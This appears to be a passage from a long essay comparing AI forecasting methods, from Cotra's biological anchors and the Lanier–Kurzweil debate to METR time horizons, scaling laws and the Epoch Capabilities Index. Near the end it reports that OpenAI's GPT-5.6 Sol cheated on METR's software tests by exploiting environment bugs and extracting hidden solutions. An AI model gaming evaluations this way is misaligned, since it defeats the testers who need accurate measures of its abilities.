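Cotra gave 65% of the weight to versions of this calculation. She gave 5% to the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, roughly 10^15 operations per second for 10^9 seconds, or 10^24 operations. She gave 10% to all the computation that animal brains performed during evolution, about 10^41 operations, and 10% to an estimate based on the size of the genome. The last 10% covered the possibility that none of these would be enough. She then projected the price of computing, the amount developers would spend, and improvements in algorithms, which she expected to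 halve the computation required every two to three years. Her median date was about 2050, with a very wide range on either side.

Because growth is exponential, the wide range of requirements becomes a narrower range of dates, just as an error in Moravec's estimate for the brain would change his forecast relatively little. Suppose that the price of computing and the amount of computation required each halve every two and a half years, the latter through better algorithms, and that spending doubles every two years. Together these give 1.3 doublings a year, so going from 10^29 to 10^35 takes about 15 years. Going from the estimate based on a human lifetime to the one based on evolution takes 43 years, if spending can keep growing for that long.

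Yudkowsky replied that estimating the wrong quantity in several ways does not make it the right one. He expected developers to find a different method that used computing power differently, instead of following Cotra's procedure at a steadily falling cost. He also applied her rate of algorithmic progress to the past. If better algorithms halve the computing power required every two to three years, then the techniques of 2006 should have needed only 8 to 16 times as much computing power as DeepMind's AlphaGo, built about ten years later, to play Go at its level. He thought this was plainly false, because in 2006 researchers could barely train networks more than a few layers deep, and making them wider did not help much.

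The history of protein-folding research supports him, because extra computing power alone did very little for Rosetta@home's established method. A steady rate of algorithmic progress can describe the average of many small improvements, but some problems had no method that worked with any amount of computing power until someone found one.

Defenders of the report say it at least gives a rough upper limit. If training a brain-sized network for long enough would work, then better methods can only bring the date forward. Yudkowsky imagined opponents arguing that if Cotra's procedure would work, her date is a useful upper limit, and if it might not, he had no grounds for calling 2050 predictably too late. He admitted that there was "some justice" in this and split his claim in two. He held that the calculation gives very little information about dates and that, for separate reasons, he expected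 AI sooner. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the leaders of Open Philanthropy, also defended the report mainly as a way of setting rough bounds.

Another reply in the same dialogue, which is harder to answer, is that Yudkowsky's reasoning would have made Moravec's forecast worse. That reasoning implies that engineers will beat any estimate based on biology, so in 1988 it would seem to imply that human-level AI would come before Moravec's date of 2010. Yudkowsky says the right answer in 1988 was "I don't know", and that he had made the mistake of naming a date himself. In 1999, as a teenager, he called 2020 the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself beyond human level.

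He also mocked the median of 2050 for being exactly thirty years away, which is where AI forecasts always fall, according to a joke by the writer Charles Platt. This is weak evidence against the forecast. Moravec's date was 22 years away when he published it, and a forecast can be thirty years out for good reasons.

Some of the report's inputs have since turned out wrong. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. Over ten years that would be 15 halvings, compared with about four at the report's rate. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median earlier, to about 2040. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, some twenty times the lowest anchor, the lifetime figure, but it did not match people across most intellectual work. This is some evidence against the lowest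 anchor, but it leaves the higher estimates open.

Yudkowsky's own technical guesses were no better. In 2021 he suspected that enlarging the existing GPT design would stop helping not far beyond GPT-3's level. Later models went well past that level, though developers also changed how they trained them. He also doubted that "mixture of experts", a technique that saves computation by running only part of a network for each input, would prove useful. Many of the largest models now use it. This mistake fits his general argument quite well, because he had said that more efficient methods would appear and that outsiders would have trouble naming them in advance.

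### Lanier on faster computers and bad software

Twenty years before the biological anchors report, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier made a similar complaint from a programmer's point of view. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) listed six beliefs that he thought had become a dogma among technologists. The fifth was that Moore's Law would accelerate the quality of information systems as well as their quantity. He accepted the hardware trend and thought that a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap product in about 30 years, but he saw no comparable progress in software.

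His example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop to make them searchable. Indexing took an hour around 1990 and all night by 2000, even though he had a much faster laptop by then. If all night means eight hours, the amount of work grew faster than the laptop's speed by about 23% a year over the decade.

Lanier offers several explanations. In many programs, the work grows faster than the data. If it grows with the square of the data, a computer 100 times as fast can handle only ten times as much data in the same time. The parts of a computer also improve at different rates. In his laptop, the disk's capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connection that read it. Lanier's third explanation is that software is brittle. It "breaks before it bends", so a small mistake can stop an entire program, and large programs accumulate old code that later programmers have to work around.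 Faster chips don't remove these mistakes and may even add to them, because companies rush out new versions to take advantage of each generation of hardware.

He also addressed the hope that a neural network might grow with Moore's Law until it became intelligent enough to rewrite its own operating system. In every example he knew, a layer that could change quickly could not change very much. Germs, for example, soon become resistant to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He concluded that Moore's Law would not overcome the problems of software "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements".

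Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re*, suspected that Kurzweil had chosen the points on his charts, which Lanier had just seen in a talk, to fit the curve. He showed how a pessimist could do the same with space exploration by starting at Sputnik and Apollo and ending with the failed Mars missions of the 1990s. He also gave the example of dinosaurs, which kept getting larger for a time. Someone extending that trend might have predicted descendants big enough to touch the moon.

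### Kurzweil's reply and the Edge discussion

Kurzweil answered that adding more points only made his trends clearer. He also rejected the dinosaur comparison, because buyers always benefit from cheaper computing, whereas animals don't always benefit from being larger. That explains why people will keep trying to improve computers, but not whether they will succeed. For that, he relied on his argument that new technologies replace exhausted ones.

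On software, he invited Lanier to try working on a fifteen-year-old computer. He argued that programs respond slowly because users keep asking them to do more, and that faster chips would soon remove the delays if people were content with the old functions. This is a good answer to the laptop example, since the newer machine was presumably indexing far more files. He also described progress in speech recognition, his own field. In 1985 a $5,000 program knew 1,000 words, needed three hours of training by its user and could not follow continuous speech. In 2001 a $50 program knew 100,000 words, needed five minutes of training and could follow continuous speech. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better programming and how much from faster computers.

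Kurzweil estimated that the productivity of programmers doubled about every six years. His evidence was that teams of three or four people could now do in a few months what 25 years earlier had taken a dozen or more people at least a year. If three people can do in three months what once took twelve people twelve months, productivity has risen 16-fold. That is four doublings in 25 years, which roughly matches his estimate. But he also estimated that hardware value for money doubled about every year. At those rates, hardware would improve a billion-fold over thirty years and programming only 32-fold, so his own estimates still imply most of the gap Lanier described.

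Kurzweil's better argument was that intelligent software might not have to be written line by line. He worked on pattern recognition, using neural networks and other methods that organise themselves in response to data. He said that such methods could become more complex without becoming as brittle as programs built from explicit rules. He also cited the software that lands aircraft and monitors hospital patients as proof that complex programs can be reliable. These examples are a weaker reply to Lanier, who had already granted that engineers can approach reliability at great expense.

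Lanier's essay drew many replies on Edge, a debate website for scientists and writers. McCarty (2000) quotes two of them at length in *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices*. In one, the historian of technology George Dyson recalled that early computers had the opposite problem, since programmers could fix their code but could not trust the machine to run it. John von Neumann showed in 1956 how to build a reliable system from unreliable parts. If three components each fail 1% of the time, independently of one another, and the system uses the majority output, it is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. Dyson claimed that bad code on good hardware would give the same results as good code on bad hardware, and that messy, fault-tolerant software might develop much as living things had.

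Dyson's comparison fails for ordinary programs because three copies of a program contain the same mistake, so a vote among them gives the wrong answer. It works better for neural networks, which spread what they have learned over many parameters. Developers can shorten each parameter from 32 bits to 8 or even 4. This introduces small errors in almost all of them, but the network often performs nearly as well as before.

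The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked which objection Lanier was making. In the passage McCarty quotes, Dennett says the technologists' dream could be impossible, or it could be possible but something we should not pursue. The brittleness of software supports only the first objection, and only as long as programmers lack another way to make software. Some other replies were more about philosophy than forecasting. Cave reports in *Artificial Stupidity* that Rodney Brooks urged Lanier to give up the idea that people differ from machines in some ineffable way.

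### The bitter lesson

The clearest statement of the view opposed to Lanier's is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training programs by trial and error). Sutton argued that AI researchers had repeatedly made the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped for a while and then held them back. The large advances came from search and learning, general methods that could use ever more computing power. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He called the lesson bitter because researchers would prefer their own insight to matter more.

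Large language models are strong evidence for Sutton. GPT-3 had over 100 times as many parameters as its predecessor GPT-2 but much the same design. It could do many tasks from only a few examples in its instructions, which GPT-2 mostly could not, and it did so without separate code for each task. This is close to the growing neural network that Lanier had doubted, and quality improved with scale more than most readers of his essay would have expected. His rule about fast-changing layers also fails here, because the code that trains a network is fairly short and stable, while the parameters it adjusts can encode abilities ranging from translation to programming.

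But computing power was not enough on its own. Yudkowsky recalls the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films. The leading entry in 2007 combined 107 models. Today's researchers would probably train one large network instead, but in 2007 nobody had a standard way to spend much more computing on a problem and get much better results. Developing one took several discoveries, including how to train deep networks and, in 2017, the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3. These are arguably the unforeseen intellectual achievements that Lanier said Moore's Law would need.

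The computing power also came only partly from Moore's Law. Training computation for leading language models has grown about five-fold a year since 2020, or about 15,000-fold in six years. Pilz and colleagues measured a 1.3-fold yearly gain in computation for the same money. At that rate, a fixed budget would have bought less than five times as much after six years. Most of the rest came from companies spending more. Even if Sutton's lesson is entirely right, a forecaster who combined it with only a hardware trend would have expected much slower progress.

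Kurzweil was largely right that learned systems would be less brittle than ordinary programs. A language model can usually handle a misspelled question that would stop a conventional program. But researchers have made a network misidentify a picture with high confidence by changing a few pixels, and a language model can give a false answer as fluently as a true one. Most of the code around these models is still the brittle, conventional kind that Lanier criticized.

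Kurzweil was less accurate about where the software would come from. He expected reverse engineering of the brain to be a critical source, although he allowed for other routes. Neural networks borrow a general idea from neuroscience, but language models came from training on huge amounts of text, not from detailed models of hundreds of brain regions. If human-level AI does arrive around 2029, he will have been right about the date even though much of his reasoning was wrong.

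### What would count as human level

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil again gives 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. He told the Guardian that year that human-level AI would match the most skilled people in most fields. He said artificial general intelligence, which he defined as doing everything any human can do but better, would arrive at the same time. He allowed a few extra years for skills such as writing prize-winning screenplays.

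Brooks uses a very different standard. In 2018, he predicted that no robot would seem as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048, or understand people as well as a six-year-old does before 2050. These tests require a body and an understanding that other people exist, so a system could do most office work and still fail them. Progress in language models is therefore weaker evidence against his dates than it seems.

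Sutton has become sceptical of language models. He follows the AI pioneer John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. In a 2025 interview he argued that language models mostly imitate what people have written and do not learn from the results of their own actions. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, and sees this as another case of his lesson, because human text is a form of built-in human knowledge. Yudkowsky is confident that human-level AI will come, but doubts predictions of when. He thinks people should plan on having no more than two years' warning, and perhaps less.

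Whether a machine passes the Turing test depends on the test's rules. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. The judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular character. Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor have had a bet since 2002 on whether a machine will pass by 2029. Their rules require three judges to interview each candidate for two hours.

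## Trend lines for AI systems in 2025 and 2026

Hardware forecasts depend on a guess about how much computing power a human-level machine would need. Many forecasters now avoid that guess by extending trends in the measured performance of AI systems. Their favourite chart comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and plots the length of task a system can complete against the system's release date. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people often share the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

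### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's suite contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. To find a task's length, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If METR has no such times, a researcher estimates the length. Each AI system then attempts every task several times, and METR scores each attempt as a success or a failure.

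METR (2026) models the chance that a system completes a task of length t as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

and fits h and β separately for each system. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Solving for the length at which the chance is 80% gives h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, imply a β of about 0.6. Its 50% horizon is 12 hours, but its 80% horizon is only about 1 hour 10 minutes.

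METR then plots the logarithm of h against release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. This is the same procedure used for the number of components on a chip, except that each point is an estimate from a fitted curve.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long a system can work alone. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A system with a two-hour horizon also does not have an even chance at every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of one and a half to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

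### Doubling times and start dates

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a 50% horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released two months earlier. The growth rate up to then depends on where the line starts. The last two columns extend each line from 320 minutes:

| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Growth per year | After 2.5 months | After one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 7 hours | 19 hours |
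| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 8 hours | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 10 hours | 92 hours |

After one year, the fastest line is nearly five times as high as the slowest. The range is still wide when the start date is fixed at 2023. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since then is 107 to 161 days, which gives a forecast of 26 to 57 hours after one year.

Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its estimated horizon of 12 hours was above all three projections. But Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% interval for that estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. All three projections fall inside that interval, so the new estimate was not enough to tell which slope was right.

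One possible reason for the faster growth since 2024 is that developers began spending much more on reinforcement learning. They can increase that spending faster than their total budget only until it makes up a large share of the total. If this explanation is right, the 89-day doubling time will not last.

The choice of tasks also affects the slope. For its January figures, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised others, producing a suite it considers better. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, mostly because of these changes. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

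The January figures also predate March 2026, when METR corrected its fitting procedure by removing a penalty that had made every success curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut would reduce the projection of 92 hours to 73 but would affect the slope much less. If the newest model in a two-year trend lost 20% and the oldest lost nothing, a doubling time of 89 days would lengthen to about 93.

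The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number moves the whole line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of four months, that would shift the date of any given horizon by about five months. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would change the slope.

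*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months. It attributes this figure to METR's original chart, but that chart showed about seven months when it appeared in March 2025. A four-month doubling time is between the 2023 and 2024 rates in the table and would multiply time horizons by eight each year.

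### Where the measurement breaks down

The best systems can now do most of METR's tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR has human times for just five of those 31. It therefore warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR added the warning in May 2026 along with its estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

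When a model's time horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks in METR's suite, the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that take a person only a few minutes. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. A logistic curve can fit a few failures on easy tasks only by becoming shallower everywhere, so it drops to 50% at a longer task length.

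Other reasonable choices also lower the estimate. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public reduces Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR thinks Opus 4.6 is simply very good at a few of them. METR also found that about one in five of its researchers' estimates of task length is wrong by more than a factor of four. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high, and correcting for this might lower the horizon by 25 to 40%. Most of these changes stay within the original confidence interval, which is wide.

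The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is even harder to interpret. METR (2026) detected more cheating by the model than by any other public model it had tested on the same setup. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. METR normally counts such attempts as failures. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that this rule gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, about the same as Opus 4.6's. Counting the attempts as successes gives more than 270 hours.

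These two values differ by a factor of 24, or 4.6 doublings, which is a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. METR considers neither value reliable. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who wants to delegate work, but it may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that used a shortcut might have been able to solve the task without it.

A tenfold increase in horizon is also easier at the short end of the chart, although it has the same height everywhere. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in 2023, so part of the growth over the next two years was easier than it looks. That can't explain the growth in 2025, when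 the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 in nine months, doubling every three and a half to four months.

### Benchmark tasks and laboratory work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and can be scored automatically. Most jobs involve vaguer goals and other people, and METR found that AI systems succeed substantially less often when people judge the whole result than when a program runs tests. METR also measures a task's length by how long it takes people who are new to the project. An experienced employee might finish a two-hour METR task several times faster.

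OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that from March to October 2026, agents' success rate on the company's own research work rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

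In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that benchmark trends are badly misleading. He calculates that the 80% horizon, the task length at which AI systems succeed 80% of the time, is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Forecasts that extend METR's trend give horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

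Part of this gap comes from the forecasts Naam chose, which are extrapolations from another index, not METR's own measurements. The longest 80% horizon in his version of METR's chart is four hours, for Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's figure of 16 minutes. Naam says METR already thought that an expert might be up to ten times as fast as the people it timed. That difference in speed would explain most of a 15-fold gap, though OpenAI's figure is from later in the year and presumably reflects newer models.

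Whether the real-world trend is slow depends on the success rate. We can apply METR's formula to OpenAI's two categories, treating them as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is close to METR's benchmark trend, while the 80% horizon barely changed. In OpenAI's data, success rose proportionally more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, so the curve of success against task length became shallower. This calculation is rough because it uses only two data points for each month, and the 80% values require extending the curve far below two hours. But it shows how someone who needs an AI system to be right half the time and someone who needs it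 to be right 80% of the time could disagree, from the same data, about whether progress is fast.

METR has begun to test less well-defined work, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest results. According to Newsroom America, METR added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a system on problems whose answers a program can check, but it is harder to train one this way to choose a good research direction. A trend line for checkable tasks may therefore continue without being much evidence of progress on other tasks.

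### Scaling laws and the cost of each gain

The trends so far run against time. Developers also plot performance against the computing power used in training, and these charts have shaped their decisions about how much to spend. A neural scaling law is a formula for this relationship. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and measured their loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next word of a text. If developers chose the model size well, the loss L followed a power law in the computing power C:

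L = constant × C^(−0.05)

On a chart with two logarithmic axes, the loss falls in a gently sloping straight line as computing power increases. Each tenfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much computing power.

The philosopher Toby Ord objected in 2025 to the way developers present such results. His *Inference Scaling and the Log-x Chart* discusses charts that plot a test score on an ordinary vertical axis against computing power on a logarithmic horizontal one. A straight line on these charts means that each equal gain requires a multiple of the computing power needed for the one before, unlike on Moore's chart, where the logarithmic scale is vertical. Suppose every tenfold increase in computing power adds 10 points to a score, and $1 buys a score of 50. A score of 60 then costs $10, 70 costs $100, and 80 costs $1,000.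 The line looks like steady progress, although going from 70 to 80 costs a hundred times as much as going from 50 to 60.

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, in one setting and 87.5% in another that used 172 times as much computing power. The score rose by about five percentage points for each tenfold increase in computing power.

Ord is right about what such a chart means at any one date, and Thompson and colleagues found the same relationship for chess and weather forecasts. The usual reply is that the price of each step keeps falling. Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms halve the computing power needed every eight months and that hardware performance per dollar doubles every two years. At those rates, the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of about four each year. A developer with a fixed budget could then afford another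 tenfold step every 20 months, and performance would rise steadily even though each step is expensive when it first becomes possible.

This reply assumes that algorithms and hardware would keep improving at the same rate if budgets stopped growing. That is doubtful because researchers use large amounts of computing power to find and test better algorithms, and growing sales pay for better chips.

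How severe the diminishing returns look also depends on whether the vertical axis shows the whole loss or only the part that a better model could remove. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula in which the loss approaches a floor of 1.69, because no model can predict text perfectly. The part of the loss above the floor falls roughly as C^(−0.15), so halving that part takes about 90 times as much computing power, rather than a million times as much.

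Measured by METR's time horizon, returns to computing power do not seem to diminish. Horizons that double every four months grow eight-fold a year, while the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about five-fold a year. As with chess, this comparison attributes to computing power some gains that came from better algorithms and training methods. Even so, it shows that a small fall in loss can accompany a large increase in the length of tasks a system can do.

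### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Individual benchmarks are poor material for long trend lines, because scores soon approach 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines many of them. Epoch AI assigns each model a capability c and each benchmark a difficulty d and a steepness a, and chooses the values so that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

comes as close as possible to the published scores. A new model can be compared with an old one even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as other models link the two sets. Epoch AI then fixes the scale by giving two models set values, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5.

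The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, in a fairly straight line on an ordinary axis. This is consistent with METR's exponential because the ECI behaves like a logarithm of the time horizon. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so 14 points a year would be 2.8 doublings, or one about every four months.

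The straight line is not evidence that AI is improving linearly rather than exponentially. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, explains that such a claim needs a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature, and argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. In Epoch AI's formula, ten more points always multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. This gives the unit a definite meaning, but the factor differs between benchmarks, and we can't tell from it whether going from 140 to 150 was as useful as going from 130 to 140.

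A change in the slope of the ECI trend is more informative than the trend's straightness, though both depend on the scale. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, and METR examined the company's internal data from August to October 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the main result, which is that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thinks most of the current speed-up probably comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

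Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The estimate also depends on which models are included. Anthropic's previous estimate was 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the slope had not lastingly changed.

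According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself warned that the index measures easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the speed-up. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up, but other kinds of spending could have. The faster slope is good evidence that something changed at one company, but there is weaker evidence about the cause, which determines whether the faster growth will continue.

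### How recent forecasts have done

On benchmarks, trend lines have mostly predicted AI progress better than the people who doubted them. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people who had excelled in earlier forecasting contests) when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts' median answer was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. In 2026, the institute said recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

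Forecasts of much faster growth than the existing trend have a mixed record. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. When the group graded its predictions for 2025, it found that the quantities it could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most qualitative predictions were on schedule. If that pace continued, events that the scenario places two years away would take about three years to arrive.

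Later evidence on the scenario is mixed. Naam finds that it overestimates by a factor of more than 100 the length of real research tasks that AI can do. By contrast, thezvi thinks the roughly twofold acceleration of research at Anthropic puts AI several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. Both could be correct, because the first comparison is about task length and the second is about research speed.

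The Anthropic report led several forecasters to bring their dates forward. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, his review of these changes, thezvi puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also asks why people who already had the companies' public statements should react so strongly to a few new points on one graph. Some of those who reacted had expected much less. He notes that METR's team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration and researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

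Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR, made one of the few forecasts with a number, a date and a range. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon METR would have measured by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, but she went higher because growth might have sped up. Within two months Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and she wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative.

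She had allowed for faster growth, but almost all of her range lies above 16 hours, where METR considers measurements with its January suite unreliable. If the forecast were judged on GPT-5.6 Sol, the result would depend on how cheating is scored. METR's usual rule would give 11.3 hours, below her 20th percentile, and the opposite rule would give over 270 hours, far above her 80th.
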